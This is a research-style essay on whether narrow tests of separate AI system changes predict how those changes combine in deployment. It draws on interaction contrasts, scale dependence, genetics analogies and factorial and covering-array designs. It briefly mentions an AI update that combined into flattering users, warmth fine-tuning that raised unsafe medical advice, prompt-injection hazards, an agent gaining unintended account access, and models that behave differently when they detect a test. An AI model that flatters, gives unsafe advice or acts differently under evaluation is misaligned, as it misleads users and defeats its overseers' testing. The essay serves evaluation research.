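# Whether narrow AI evaluations predict how components interact in deployment

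## What it means for the effects of components to add up

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent has many parts: a language model, the instructions placed before every conversation, a memory of earlier sessions, tools, and filters on what goes in and out. Developers change these parts often and usually test each change separately. Changes that improve the results, or at least do no harm, go into the next release together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this routine for ChatGPT. It also describes an April 2025 update in which changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model flatter its users. Developers normally test the combined version before release, but these tests too cover far fewer situations than the system will meet in use.

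The routine assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. If one change raises the rate of some error by one percentage point and another raises it by two, then both together should raise it by about three, in daily use as well as in the tests. This is sometimes true. The terms for describing when it is true, and how far off it is when it isn't, come mostly from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers have long studied what happens to people exposed to two things at once.

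### Components, interventions and environments

A component is any separable part of an AI system, such as a tool, a line of a prompt, a memory module, a filter, or a part inside the network itself. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, also count retrieval systems, fine-tuning tools and stored user preferences. They point out that the number of components depends on the observer's access. An outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as one component, while a developer with internal access sees a model, output filters, review queues and a customisation layer. If two of these parts affect each other badly, the auditor can observe the result but cannot switch one off to see what changes.

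An intervention is a deliberate change to a model or system. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) use the word for updates to a model after its main training, such as correcting a fact, compressing the model so that it runs on a phone, or removing hazardous knowledge. They note that researchers develop these methods largely in isolation, although the owner of a deployed model may need to apply several to the same model. A new instruction or tool is also an intervention, but on the scaffold, the software around a model that makes it an agent.

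The environment is the set of conditions under which someone measures behaviour: the task, the users, the format of the prompt, the available tools and the length of the session. A narrow evaluation tests a system in a small set of environments compared with those it will meet in use. An evaluation with ten thousand questions is still narrow if each is a single short request and the customers hold conversations that last for hours.

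### The interaction contrast

Suppose we make two changes to a system, A and B, and measure an outcome Y, such as the percentage of conversations in which the system does something unwanted. The effect of A alone is Y(A only) − Y(neither), and likewise for B. The two effects are additive when their sum equals the joint effect, Y(both) − Y(neither). An interaction is a departure from additivity, meaning that the effect of A depends on whether B is present. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines the word this way and warns that it implies nothing about mechanism. For example, two components can interact in this sense without exchanging any data.

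Subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect gives a single number, the interaction contrast:

I = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

The last term, Y(neither), is added back because it is part of both single-change results, so subtracting them removes it twice. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives the same formula for the risk of disease.

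The contrast can be large in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reports lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone, and 4.50% for both. Adding the separate effects to the baseline predicts only 1.51% for both. The contrast is therefore 2.99 percentage points (pp), or about three extra cancers for every hundred people exposed to both. Effects that don't add up in percentage points may still multiply as ratios, so the choice of scale matters. Differences in percentage points, unlike ratios, translate directly into numbers of people or conversations harmed.

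The contrast can also be negative, in which case a sum can overstate the damage. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted four hazards in the surroundings of AI agents, including prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). The drops in pass rate from each hazard alone added up to 67.3 points, but the hazards together lowered the pass rate by only 38.2 points, probably because they often break the same tasks and a task can fail only once. However, 18.9% of the kinds of failure in the combined runs did not appear in any of the corresponding single-hazard runs.

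Measuring I takes four results, which are the four cells of the smallest factorial experiment, a design that tests components in combination as well as alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, use this design on agents whose prompts, memory and tools receive separate updates. They illustrate the danger with a system that lets everyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts on a list. A prompt update adds Bob to the group, and a memory update adds an account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to that account, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list. Together they do give him access, yet a reviewer who had approved each update on its own would have had no reason to object to either.

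Testing each change against the old system fills three of the four cells and leaves out Y(both). Ablation, which means removing or disabling one component to see what changes, instead compares the full system with versions that lack one part. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that an ablation result holds for the configuration in which the component was removed. It recommends full factorial experiments where the budget allows, but says a series of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence does not support. That advice is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether a memory module is useful, but it does not help someone who has to predict how an untested combination will perform.

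### A worked example with two environments

The figures below are invented. A developer tests two changes, A and B, in short chats. Customers also use the system for long chats with memory of earlier sessions. Each cell gives the share of chats with some unwanted behaviour.

| Environment | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test chats | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 0 |
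| Long chats with memory | 2% | 3% | 4% | 15% | +10 pp |

In the short chats, A adds one percentage point, B adds two, and together they add three, so the contrast is 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0. In the long chats, it is 15 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 10. If 30% of chats in deployment are long, the average contrast there is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 pp, compared with zero in the test. The overall rate of the unwanted behaviour is then 8%, not the 5% the developer expected. Over a million chats, that is 80,000 cases instead of 50,000.

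Testing more short chats would only have made the developer more certain of the estimate of zero, which is correct for short chats. Testing each change separately in long chats would not have helped either, because A alone still gives 3% there and B alone still gives 4%. The problem appears in only one of the eight cells, the one with both changes and long chats, so a developer who reasonably tests fewer combinations or fewer environments can miss it. This is called an environment-dependent interaction, one whose size or sign changes from one environment to another.

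Averages can also hide an interaction. A component's main effect is the average change it makes in the outcome across the settings of the other components. In the long chats, A adds 1 pp without B and 11 pp with B, so its main effect is 6 pp, even though A doesn't add 6 pp in any version of the system that anyone could run. Berrington de González and Cox cite a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease in men and with no detectable difference in women. They call a pooled figure for the two sexes meaningless.

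Ablations in the long chats would mislead in the opposite direction. Removing A from the full system lowers the rate by 11 points, and removing B lowers it by 12. These drops add up to 23 points, but the full system is only 13 points worse than the one with neither change. Each removal also removes the 10-point interaction, so adding the two results counts it twice.

### Three separate questions

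Discussions of whether tests predict deployment tend to run together three questions, each of which needs different data:

- Do the components interact in the tests?
- Is the interaction the same in other environments?
- Does the total score of the assembled system carry over to deployment?

Four measurements in the test environment are enough to determine, up to sampling error, whether the components interact there. In the example, the components do not interact, but this result is established only for the test environment.

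Checking whether the interaction is the same elsewhere takes the same four measurements in at least one more environment. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a treatment seems to work better in some of a trial's hospitals than in others. Berrington de González and Cox write that if an important factor shows no interaction with the conditions around it, this is "a partial base for hope" that the conclusion will generalise. For AI systems, generalising requires more, because the quantity that must stay constant is itself an interaction between two components. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent can contain two updates that no validation run has used together, so their interaction stays latent until a later task uses both. An interaction of constant size doesn't prevent prediction, because a developer can measure it once and include it in the forecast, but an interaction that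 changes between testing and deployment makes the forecast unreliable.

Whether the total score carries over from the tests to deployment depends only on Y(both) in each. The score can fail to carry over even when the components don't interact. If the long chats had given 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%, the contrast would be zero in both environments, but the full system would still misbehave in 9% of long chats against 5% of short ones, simply because long chats are harder. The total can also carry over when the contrast doesn't. If the long chats had given 2%, 2%, 2% and 5%, the total would have stayed at 5% while the contrast rose from 0 to 3 pp.

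The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. In one of its examples, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that a benchmark score can fail to predict reliability outside the benchmark. But the example involves one intervention and no second component, so it doesn't show whether the effects of components add up.

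For many commercial systems, outsiders cannot check even the total effect of the components. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely deployed agents and found safety evaluations specific to the agent, rather than the underlying model, for only four. Developers may well run such tests without publishing the results, but a published score for the model alone does not show how the tools, memory and prompts around it behave together.

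### Why safety outcomes can differ from capability scores

A capability score is usually an average over many tasks. If two components interact badly on a few of them, the score drops only a little, and a buyer choosing between two coding agents has little reason to care. Other differences between the products may outweigh a contrast of 3 percentage points, or even one of 10 points on a small subset of the tasks.

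*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument in which the developer uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the specific setting where people will use it. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument convinces. One rare combination of components with a severe outcome can defeat such an argument, whatever the average is. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to proposals that would split the case for an advanced AI system into pieces, such as a separate one for pretraining, because they think this undermines the method's main strength, which is that it judges the system as a whole.

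On one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found 1,243 cases in which the original agent was safe and each of two updates was safe alone. In 19 of these, the two updates together produced a safety violation. The average contrast over all the cases is therefore only about 1.5 percentage points, but within the 19 the contrast is as large as it can be, because the violation occurs only with both updates.

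Tests can also miss an interaction because it is rare, even when the test chats are a fair sample of real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour can be absent from the tests simply because they are so much smaller. Suppose that A and B together cause a dangerous action in one session out of 20,000 and that neither ever does so alone. The average contrast is 0.005 pp. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen sessions with both changes in place would show no dangerous actions about 95 times in 100, yet a service with a million such sessions a day would see about 50 dangerous actions daily.

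Averages adequately describe some safety problems, such as a slightly higher rate of needlessly curt refusals, but they don't convey the seriousness of a capability problem like a coding agent that very occasionally deletes a customer's database. How much a rare interaction matters depends on how bad the worst outcome is and whether anyone can undo it.

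## What theory says a limited set of tests can establish

Some limits on what tests can show about a combination are arithmetic and would hold even if every measurement were exact. The simplest concerns the units used to measure the outcome.

### Additivity depends on the scale

Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks with neither of two changes, on 20% with either one alone and on 40% with both. In percentage points, the contrast is 40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = +10. But each change doubles the failure rate whether or not the other is present, so the contrast is zero on a log scale, where doubling always adds the same amount. The result is different again for success rates, which are 90%, 80%, 80% and 60%. If the two changes' effects on the success rate multiplied, the rate with both would be about 71% instead of 60%.

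Disagreement between scales is the normal case. If the contrast is zero in percentage points, then Y(both) = Y(A only) + Y(B only) − Y(neither). If it is also zero on logarithms, then Y(both) × Y(neither) = Y(A only) × Y(B only). Putting the first equation into the second gives

(Y(A only) − Y(neither)) × (Y(B only) − Y(neither)) = 0

so at least one of the changes has no effect on its own. Two changes that each have an effect alone must interact on at least one of the two scales. A statement that two components "don't interact" is therefore incomplete until it names the scale.

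Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. One of their examples is a Swedish study of asbestos and smoking. The risk of lung cancer was 21.7 times as high for smokers as for people exposed to neither, 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for those exposed to both. Additive effects would have given 30.9 for the combined exposure, and multiplicative effects 221.3. The observed figure was statistically compatible with the additive prediction but significantly below the multiplicative one, so the same data show no significant interaction in absolute risk and a strong negative interaction in ratios. The study was meant to inform policy, and the additive result implied that asbestos workers did not need a special programme to stop smoking, since smoking added about as much absolute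 risk for them as for anyone else.

Some interactions remain on every reasonable scale. In a large British study that Berrington de González and Cox cite, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the usual risk of endometrial cancer, while obese users had 0.67 times the usual risk. Rescaling that preserves the order of risks cannot turn an increase into a decrease, so it cannot make these two effects equal. Berrington de González and Cox consider such reversals relatively rare, and warn that an analyst who accepts only reversals as evidence of interaction will overlook important interactions that a change of scale could remove.

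The same reasoning covers a case that matters more for safety, in which the two changes have no effect alone but cause a failure together. The effect of A is then zero without B and positive with it. No order-preserving transformation can make those two effects equal, so the interaction does not depend on the choice of units. One example is the agent that gained access to a bank account only after two separate updates.

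The choice of scale also affects forecasts for new environments. Suppose the failure rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 40% come from easy tasks, and that every rate is twice as high on hard tasks, at 20%, 40%, 40% and 80%. The contrast grows from 10 to 20 percentage points, although each change still doubles the rate. A developer who modelled the ratios would need only the new baseline to predict the other three rates. It therefore makes sense to look for a scale on which the effects stay stable, then convert the forecast back into percentage points.

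Such a scale may not exist. In the invented example of short and long chats, three of the four rates were the same in both environments, but the rate with both changes was 5% in one and 15% in the other. On any scale where the effects add up, the first three rates determine the fourth. A single scale for both environments would therefore have to give 5% and 15% the same value.

### How much the untested environments can hide

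In percentage points, the contrast in deployment is a weighted average of the contrasts in the separate environments, with each environment's share of real use as its weight. Let q be the share of real use that the test environments cover, and I(tested) the average contrast there, weighted in the same way. Then

I(deployment) = q × I(tested) + (1 − q) × I(untested)

The tests contain no information about the last term, but its size is limited. If the outcome is a failure rate between 0 and 1, the contrast is at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, which occurs when the system always fails with both changes or with neither, and never fails with just one. The opposite pattern gives the minimum, −2. The contrast in deployment therefore lies within 2(1 − q) of q × I(tested).

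With 90% coverage and a tested contrast of zero, the contrast in deployment can still be anywhere from −20 to +20 percentage points. Both ends are possible, so narrowing the range with the same data requires an added assumption, as this table illustrates.

| Share of real use covered | No assumption | Neither change ever lowers the failure rate | No failure rate above 5% in untested use |
|---|---|---|---|
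| 70% | ±60 pp | ±30 pp | ±3 pp |
| 90% | ±20 pp | ±10 pp | ±1 pp |
| 99% | ±2 pp | ±1 pp | ±0.1 pp |

The assumption in the last column helps most, but it is a claim about how the full system behaves in environments where nobody has tested it. A developer might defend it by noting that the system has never failed more than 5% of the time anywhere, but that defense relies on the kind of extrapolation the bound was supposed to replace.

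Testing the changes one at a time in the missing environments is of limited help. In the example, long chats made up 30% of use, so with no tests there, the range for the contrast in deployment is ±60 pp. If the developer measures the rates of 2%, 3% and 4% in long chats but never tries both changes together, the contrast for long chats is the unknown fourth rate minus 5 points. That puts it between −5 and +95 pp, and the contrast in deployment is between −1.5 and +28.5 pp. The developer has nearly ruled out a negative interaction but has learned little about a harmful one.

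Developers cannot achieve the coverage required for rare and severe outcomes. In the earlier example of a rare dangerous action, a developer who relies on coverage alone can rule out the average contrast of 0.005 percentage points only if untested environments make up at most 25 sessions in a million.

These limits are worst cases. In the example, the true contrast in deployment was 3 pp, far inside the limits, and most real interactions are presumably far below 2. The bound is useful mainly for checking arguments. If someone infers from tests covering 90% of use that an interaction in deployment is below 1 pp, the tests alone only support a limit of 20 pp. The tighter figure depends on an assumption, and a reviewer can ask what it is.

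The weighted average is correct only if the changes don't alter the mix of environments. Suppose the system fails in 2% of short chats and 10% of long ones, whatever components it has. Half of chats are long when customers get both a memory and a new search tool, and one in ten is long otherwise. The overall failure rate is then 2.8% with neither component or only one, and 6% with both. The contrast over all chats is 3.2 pp, although it is zero within short chats and within long chats. A test suite with a fixed mix of tasks cannot detect this effect, however well the mix matches today's use.

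### An analysis of variance describes the range sampled

Researchers who vary several factors at once often summarise the results with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the outcome into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that a small interaction part does not show that the factors work more or less independently. He was criticising the use of such analyses to divide human traits, including IQ, between genes and environment.

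Lewontin starts from the norm of reaction, a curve that gives the trait of one genotype in each environment. An analysis of variance averages over the genotypes and environments in the sample instead of recovering these curves, so Lewontin calls it a "local analysis". In one of his diagrams, two genotypes have the same hump-shaped response to temperature but peak at different temperatures. The following invented scores show the same pattern.

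| Temperature (°C) | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 96 | 96 | 64 | 0 |
| Genotype 2 | 0 | 19 | 36 | 64 | 96 | 96 | 64 |

Two biologists can correctly calculate different results from the same two curves if they sample different temperatures. One who samples 14, 15 and 16 degrees equally will attribute 85% of the variation to genotype, 14% to temperature and 1% to their interaction. In that range, genotype 1 looks superior and the effects look additive. One who samples 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 degrees will attribute none of the variation to genotype, 58% to temperature and 42% to the interaction.

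Lewontin then examines the reasons people give for assuming additivity. Some regard it as simply the most economical hypothesis, which he calls a prejudice. Others defend it as a first approximation, like the straight line that approximates a curve near a point. He replies that such an approximation is justified only near that point, so it cannot support a conclusion about distant environments. A further argument is that the measured interaction was small. That is circular, in his view, because a restricted range of environments usually leads to a severe underestimate of the interaction over the whole range. A developer who finds no interaction on a benchmark and adds up the effects for deployment is relying on this last argument. (Lewontin's remaining category is additivity assumed because it suits a conclusion already reached.)

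He also describes traits that vary little within the range of environments a species has historically encountered and much more outside it. Something similar could happen to an AI system if its developers keep adjusting it until it behaves well on a fixed set of tests. Its components would then seem to have small, well-behaved effects precisely in the conditions the developers tested. This is only an analogy, and evolution differs from software development in many ways.

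The argument proves that an interaction can be small where it was measured and large elsewhere. It doesn't establish how often this happens, and Lewontin had few data. His main animal example was the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, where the survival curves of many genotypes cross.

Yeast researchers have since tested pairs of genes on a much larger scale, with mixed results. *Environmental robustness of the global yeast genetic interaction network* (2021) covers 30,000 pairs of genes in 14 conditions. New interactions appeared in some conditions, but most of the observed interactions stayed the same. By contrast, *Genetic interaction profiles of regulatory kinases differ between environmental conditions* compares interactions in cells short of nutrients or starved of them with a standard reference set from cells in rich medium, and finds no significant correlation between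 the two. In *Differential genetic interactions of yeast stress response MAPK pathways*, most of the interactions that appeared or changed under one kind of stress did not do so under others. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the results suggest that many interactions are stable across moderately different environments, but that interactions measured in rich medium are a poor guide to those in starving cells.

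### Strong interactions can look additive

Even a large and accurate additive component is weak evidence about the underlying mechanism. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) reports that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variation in a trait, and often for nearly all of it, even though genes work in networks full of interactions. Part of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so purely additive effects should make identical twins correlate twice as strongly. Averaged over 86 traits, the correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins.

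Hill and colleagues explain the puzzle by how common the gene variants are. In their example, two genes affect a trait only through their interaction, so a variant of one gene raises or lowers the trait depending on the other gene. If both variants of each gene are equally common, the additive share of the variation is zero. If one variant of each gene has a frequency of 10%, the additive share is 88%. Over a realistic spread of frequencies, in which most genes have one rare variant, the additive share is 87% to 92%. When one variant of a gene is rare, nearly everyone has the common one, so the other gene has nearly the same effect in everyone. The interaction still exists, but few individuals have the combination of variants that would reveal it.

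The same calculation works for software. Suppose one component writes files in a new format and another reads them, so a task fails when exactly one of the two is switched on and succeeds otherwise. Each is on in 10% of sessions, independently of the other. The best additive formula accounts for 78% of the variation in failures, which many analysts would consider a good fit. But for the 1% of sessions with both components on, it predicts a failure rate of 162%, when the true rate is zero. If the next release switches both on for everyone, the formula will be wrong about every session. The error here is a false alarm, but if failures and successes were swapped, the formula would predict a failure rate below zero for sessions that always fail.

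*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) also argues that the share of variation a formula captures doesn't show how the genes work. The usual method fits additive effects first, as closely as possible, and assigns only the remainder to interaction. Huang and Mackay instead fitted a purely interactive formula first. It too captured a large share of the variation, even in simulated data where the true effects were additive. They then applied the approach to the heights of 5,497 people, pairing genetic markers at random, and the interactive formula appeared to explain even more of the variation than the additive one. They don't take this as evidence that height depends on interactions between random pairs of genes.

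Experimental crosses of yeast are a stricter test. Each parent's variant occurs in about half the offspring, so interactions aren't missed because the variants are rare. *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross* (Bloom, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2012) measured 46 growth traits in 1,008 offspring of two strains. It estimated that interactions accounted for between 2% and 50% of the genetic variation, depending on the trait. But a search through all pairs of locations in the genome found only 23 interacting pairs. A search limited to pairs in which one location had an effect of its own found 78.

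A follow-up with 4,390 offspring and 20 traits, *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues, 2015), found 205 and 266 pairs in the corresponding searches, so the number of known interactions rose steeply with the size of the experiment. Additive effects still accounted for much more of the variation in a typical trait, 43% compared with about 9% for interactions between pairs. The largest single interaction explained 3.3% of the variation in its trait, compared with 26% for the largest additive effect.

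*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (Cromie, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest of these crosses, with eight founding strains and 9,344 offspring, each grown in ten conditions. For every condition, the researchers identified the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes. Of these 1,200 interactions, 687 were statistically significant, but each typically explained only 1.5% of the variation. Adding interactions to the additive models hardly improved predictions for offspring left out of the fitting. Interactions explaining more than 5% occurred in only two conditions, growth on galactose and growth with the toxic metal cadmium, and the largest explained 16.5%. Two founders' variants of the gene *WHI2* promoted growth in four conditions and inhibited it in three others.

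These results support the use of additive models within the population from which the data come, where they often predict well. An animal breeder can use them without knowing how any gene works, and Hill and colleagues recommend doing so. Huang and Mackay, despite their criticisms, agree that the classical model predicts the resemblance between relatives and the response to selection. Similarly, an additive model is a reasonable first choice for an AI developer forecasting the average score of new combinations drawn from the same pool of components and tasks.

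The defence covers averages in a population that stays roughly the same. Hill and colleagues warn that if interactions are real, a gene's effect may vary widely between populations with different gene frequencies and fail to replicate. This is because, as Lee and Chow (2013) explain in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, a gene's average effect is a weighted average of the changes it would cause in different contexts, with weights that depend on the population. In one of their examples, replacing the first copy of a gene raises a trait by 3 units and replacing the second lowers it by 2, so even the sign of the average depends on how common each starting point is.

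Main effects measured in tests have the same weakness. *Gene-Environment Interaction in the Era of Precision Medicine* (Álvarez-Castro, 2020) gives the example of a risk gene that matters only for people with a certain exposure, so its average effect shrinks towards zero as the exposure becomes rarer. Similarly, suppose a new prompt causes 10 extra failures per hundred tasks, but only when a search tool is on. If the tool is on in 10% of test runs and 80% of real sessions, the prompt's main effect is 1 percentage point in tests and 8 in real sessions, even though neither the prompt nor the tool has changed.

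### What would justify extrapolation

Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when a result from one setting carries over to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) defines transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population in which only observation is possible. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where the two populations may differ. A set of rules then determines, before anyone looks at data, whether the researcher can use the experiments to calculate the effect in the new population, and which measurements from each population the calculation needs. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) includes examples of causal models that rule out any transfer.

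In the simplest favourable case, the interaction between two components depends on the environment only through a few known features, such as session length. The developer can then use reweighting, which means measuring the contrast in tests for each value of those features and averaging the results, weighted by how common each value is in deployment. In the example of the two kinds of chat, this gives the correct 3 pp even if only one test in twenty was a long chat. The developer only has to count the long chats in deployment, without running an experiment there. Reweighting requires knowing which features matter, measuring them in real use, and having tested every kind of environment that occurs there.

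For AI systems, the hardest part is probably knowing which features are relevant. Behaviour may depend on many things, such as the wording of a request, the language, the order of earlier messages and the tools available. Twenty features with two values each define about a million environments, and each environment needs four measurements. Developers can't safely shorten the list by checking which features alter each component's separate effect, because in the example the length of the chat was relevant but altered neither effect. Medical researchers can also fail to identify the relevant features. Berrington de González and Cox describe an analysis of eleven studies of stressful life events and breast cancer. Whether a study had adjusted for the main confounding factors partly explained why results disagreed, but significant differences remained among the studies that had adjusted, and no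 recorded feature of the studies accounted for them.

AI developers have a large advantage over geneticists. Lewontin notes that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype cannot grow up in many environments. But developers can run identical copies of a system in as many environments as the budget allows, with each component on or off. They can therefore measure the equivalent curves, at least in environments someone has thought of and can reproduce.

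Some evaluators can measure these features in real use more easily than others. A company that hosts its own model can count long sessions and see which tools were on, but it may not be able to tell whether a user is a doctor or a worried patient, or what happens to the answer afterwards. Outside evaluators usually lack even the logs, and the developer of a model that people download and run themselves may have none. The counts also have to describe use after the change, because a new component can alter how people use the system, as memory and search did in the example by leading to longer chats. Lewontin identifies the same problem in biology, where an organism whose genotype makes it tolerate heat badly may seek out cooler places.

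The clearest requirement is that the tests cover every relevant kind of environment. If they contain no long chats, there is no contrast to reweight, and only the bound of 2(1 − q) applies to that share of use. The same problem arises whenever customers connect a system to tools that did not exist when it was tested. Attackers increase the share of untested use by searching for conditions the developer missed and then using them repeatedly. And if a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is in a test, the relevant feature is the test itself, which by definition no test can fully vary.

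A developer doesn't need to know the relevant features if they draw environments at random from real use and run all four versions of the system in each. The average contrast in such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the average contrast in deployment, for the mix of use at that time. Ordinary benchmarks are not random samples, because their designers choose the tasks. Berrington de González and Cox similarly criticize treating the hospitals in a medical trial as a random sample, because they are unlikely to represent any meaningful population. A developer can easily replay a stored conversation, but cannot always replay a session in which an agent sent emails or changed a customer's records, and an unexpected interaction could do the most harm in such sessions.

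## How interactions are detected

A developer can measure each change to a system precisely and still learn nothing about how the changes combine. John D. Cook illustrates this with a website that needs a photo of a car or a truck, in red or blue. Users prefer a blue truck to a red truck in one test and to a blue car in the next, so the site chooses the blue truck. But nobody has shown them a red car, which they might like best. Testing a thousand users in each comparison would not reveal that preference, but dividing a hundred users among all four photos might.

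### Adding a component and removing it

Developers usually test a component either by adding it to a bare system or by removing it from the full one. In the long chats of the earlier example, the failure rates were 2% with neither change, 3% with A only, 4% with B only and 15% with both. Adding A to the bare system raises the rate by 1 point, while removing A from the full system lowers it by 11. The difference is 10 points, the same as the interaction contrast, and a rearrangement of the formula for the contrast shows that this always holds:

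I = [Y(both) − Y(B only)] − [Y(A only) − Y(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of A in the full system and the second is its effect in the bare one. Measuring the interaction requires both tests, because each uses only two of the four cells.

With more than two components, the difference between the two tests of A equals the sum of all the interactions that involve A. For ten components, a developer can make this comparison for every component with only 22 versions of the system: the bare system, the full system, ten versions with a single component and ten that lack a single component. A large difference shows that A interacts with at least one other component, but not which one. A difference of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because a harmful interaction with one component can cancel a protective one with another.

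### Full and fractional factorial experiments

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components. If each of k components is either on or off, there are 2^k combinations, which is 32 for five components, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. The number of trials doesn't have to grow as fast, because every trial provides information about every component. If a developer spreads a fixed number of trials evenly over all the combinations, the average contrast between A and B is about as precise with ten components as with two. The extra work is in building and running so many versions, some of which may make no sense, such as one with a memory filter but no memory.

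A fractional factorial experiment tests only some of the possible combinations of components, chosen in a regular pattern. The table shows four of the eight combinations of three components, A, B and C. A and B behave as they do in the long chats, and C has no effect.

| Run | A | B | C | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | 2% |
| 2 | on | off | off | 3% |
| 3 | off | on | off | 4% |
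| 4 | on | on | on | 15% |

The average failure rate is 8.5% with C on and 3.5% with C off, so C appears to add 5 points. A developer who trusts this result will remove a harmless component. C is on exactly when A and B are in the same state, so the interaction between A and B looks like an effect of C. In the other four combinations, C appears to lower the rate by 5 points. Averaging the two halves gives the correct effect of zero, but this requires running the full factorial.

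Statisticians call this confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the estimate for the third factor is the sum of its main effect and the interaction of the other two. The design therefore relies on the interaction being small, which NIST calls a "sparsity of effects" assumption. A developer cannot use it to test whether effects add up, because it assumes that they do. According to course notes from the University of South Carolina, an experimenter who wrongly makes this assumption may declare a main effect significant when there is none.

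Larger fractions are safer. In NIST's example of testing six factors in 16 runs instead of 64, the main effects are mixed up with three-factor interactions, which are usually smaller. But some two-factor interactions are still mixed up with each other, so the experiment can show that an interaction exists without showing which pair is responsible.

Cook suggests testing factors in stages. With nine factors, an experimenter could test five, keep the one that matters most and test it with the four not yet tested. This approach misses any interaction between a discarded factor and one of those last four. Cook considers it better to use data to decide which interactions to ignore than to assume without data that none matter.

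### Covering arrays

For any two of the three components, the four runs in the table also include all four combinations of on and off. A set of tests with this property is a covering array for pairs, which software testers use to find faults that occur only when two particular settings are combined.

Testing every pair of options takes far fewer tests than testing every full combination. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) describes an online store with four settings that have three options each. Nine tests cover every pair of options, compared with 81 for every full combination. With 20 settings of five options each, as few as 45 tests cover all pairs, although there are about 95 trillion combinations. Arrays can also cover larger groups. In an example from NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a word processor has ten text styles that can each be on or off, and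 13 tests cover every on/off combination of any three styles.

Covering arrays work well for faults that appear every time the settings are combined. An AI system that fails in 15% of long chats with A and B would pass a single test 85% of the time, and a developer would need 19 such chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure would not prove an interaction, because 2% to 4% of chats fail without the combination. A developer can use the array to choose which versions to run, but still needs many trials of each to estimate the contrast.

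Testers must also know the correct result of each test. NIST calls this the oracle problem. Checking only for crashes takes little effort but misses programs that run normally and give wrong answers. The problem is worse for a chatbot, whose harmful answers may look much like its good ones.

### Regression with an interaction term

Regression expresses the contrast as one coefficient in a fitted formula. Let a be 1 when A is on and 0 when it is off, and define b in the same way for B. The formula is

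Y = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

For the long chats, the coefficients are 2, 1, 2 and 10. The last term counts only when both components are on, so its coefficient, c₃, is the interaction contrast. Berrington de González and Cox write that researchers detect interactions essentially by comparing how well models with and without such terms fit the data.

The coefficient c₁ is the effect of A when B is off (1 point), but it is easy to mistake for A's main effect (6 points). If the analyst codes "off" as −0.5 and "on" as +0.5, the coefficients of A and B become their main effects, 6 and 7, and the interaction coefficient stays at 10.

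The type of regression also determines the scale. Analysts often use logistic regression for outcomes such as pass or fail. It works with odds, the number of failures for each success. Its interaction term is zero when the components' effects on the odds multiply. In the short chats, the rate was 2% with neither change, 3% and 4% with one change, and 5% with both. Multiplying the effects on the odds predicts 5.9% with both, so logistic regression would give a negative interaction, although the contrast in percentage points is zero.

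Ten components have 45 possible pairwise terms and twenty have 190, so a model that includes them can easily fit noise. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, and a formula with pairwise terms predicted left-out combinations less accurately than one with only main effects. This can happen even if the interactions are real, because 32 noisy averages are too few to estimate 16 coefficients well.

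### Shapley values and Harsanyi dividends

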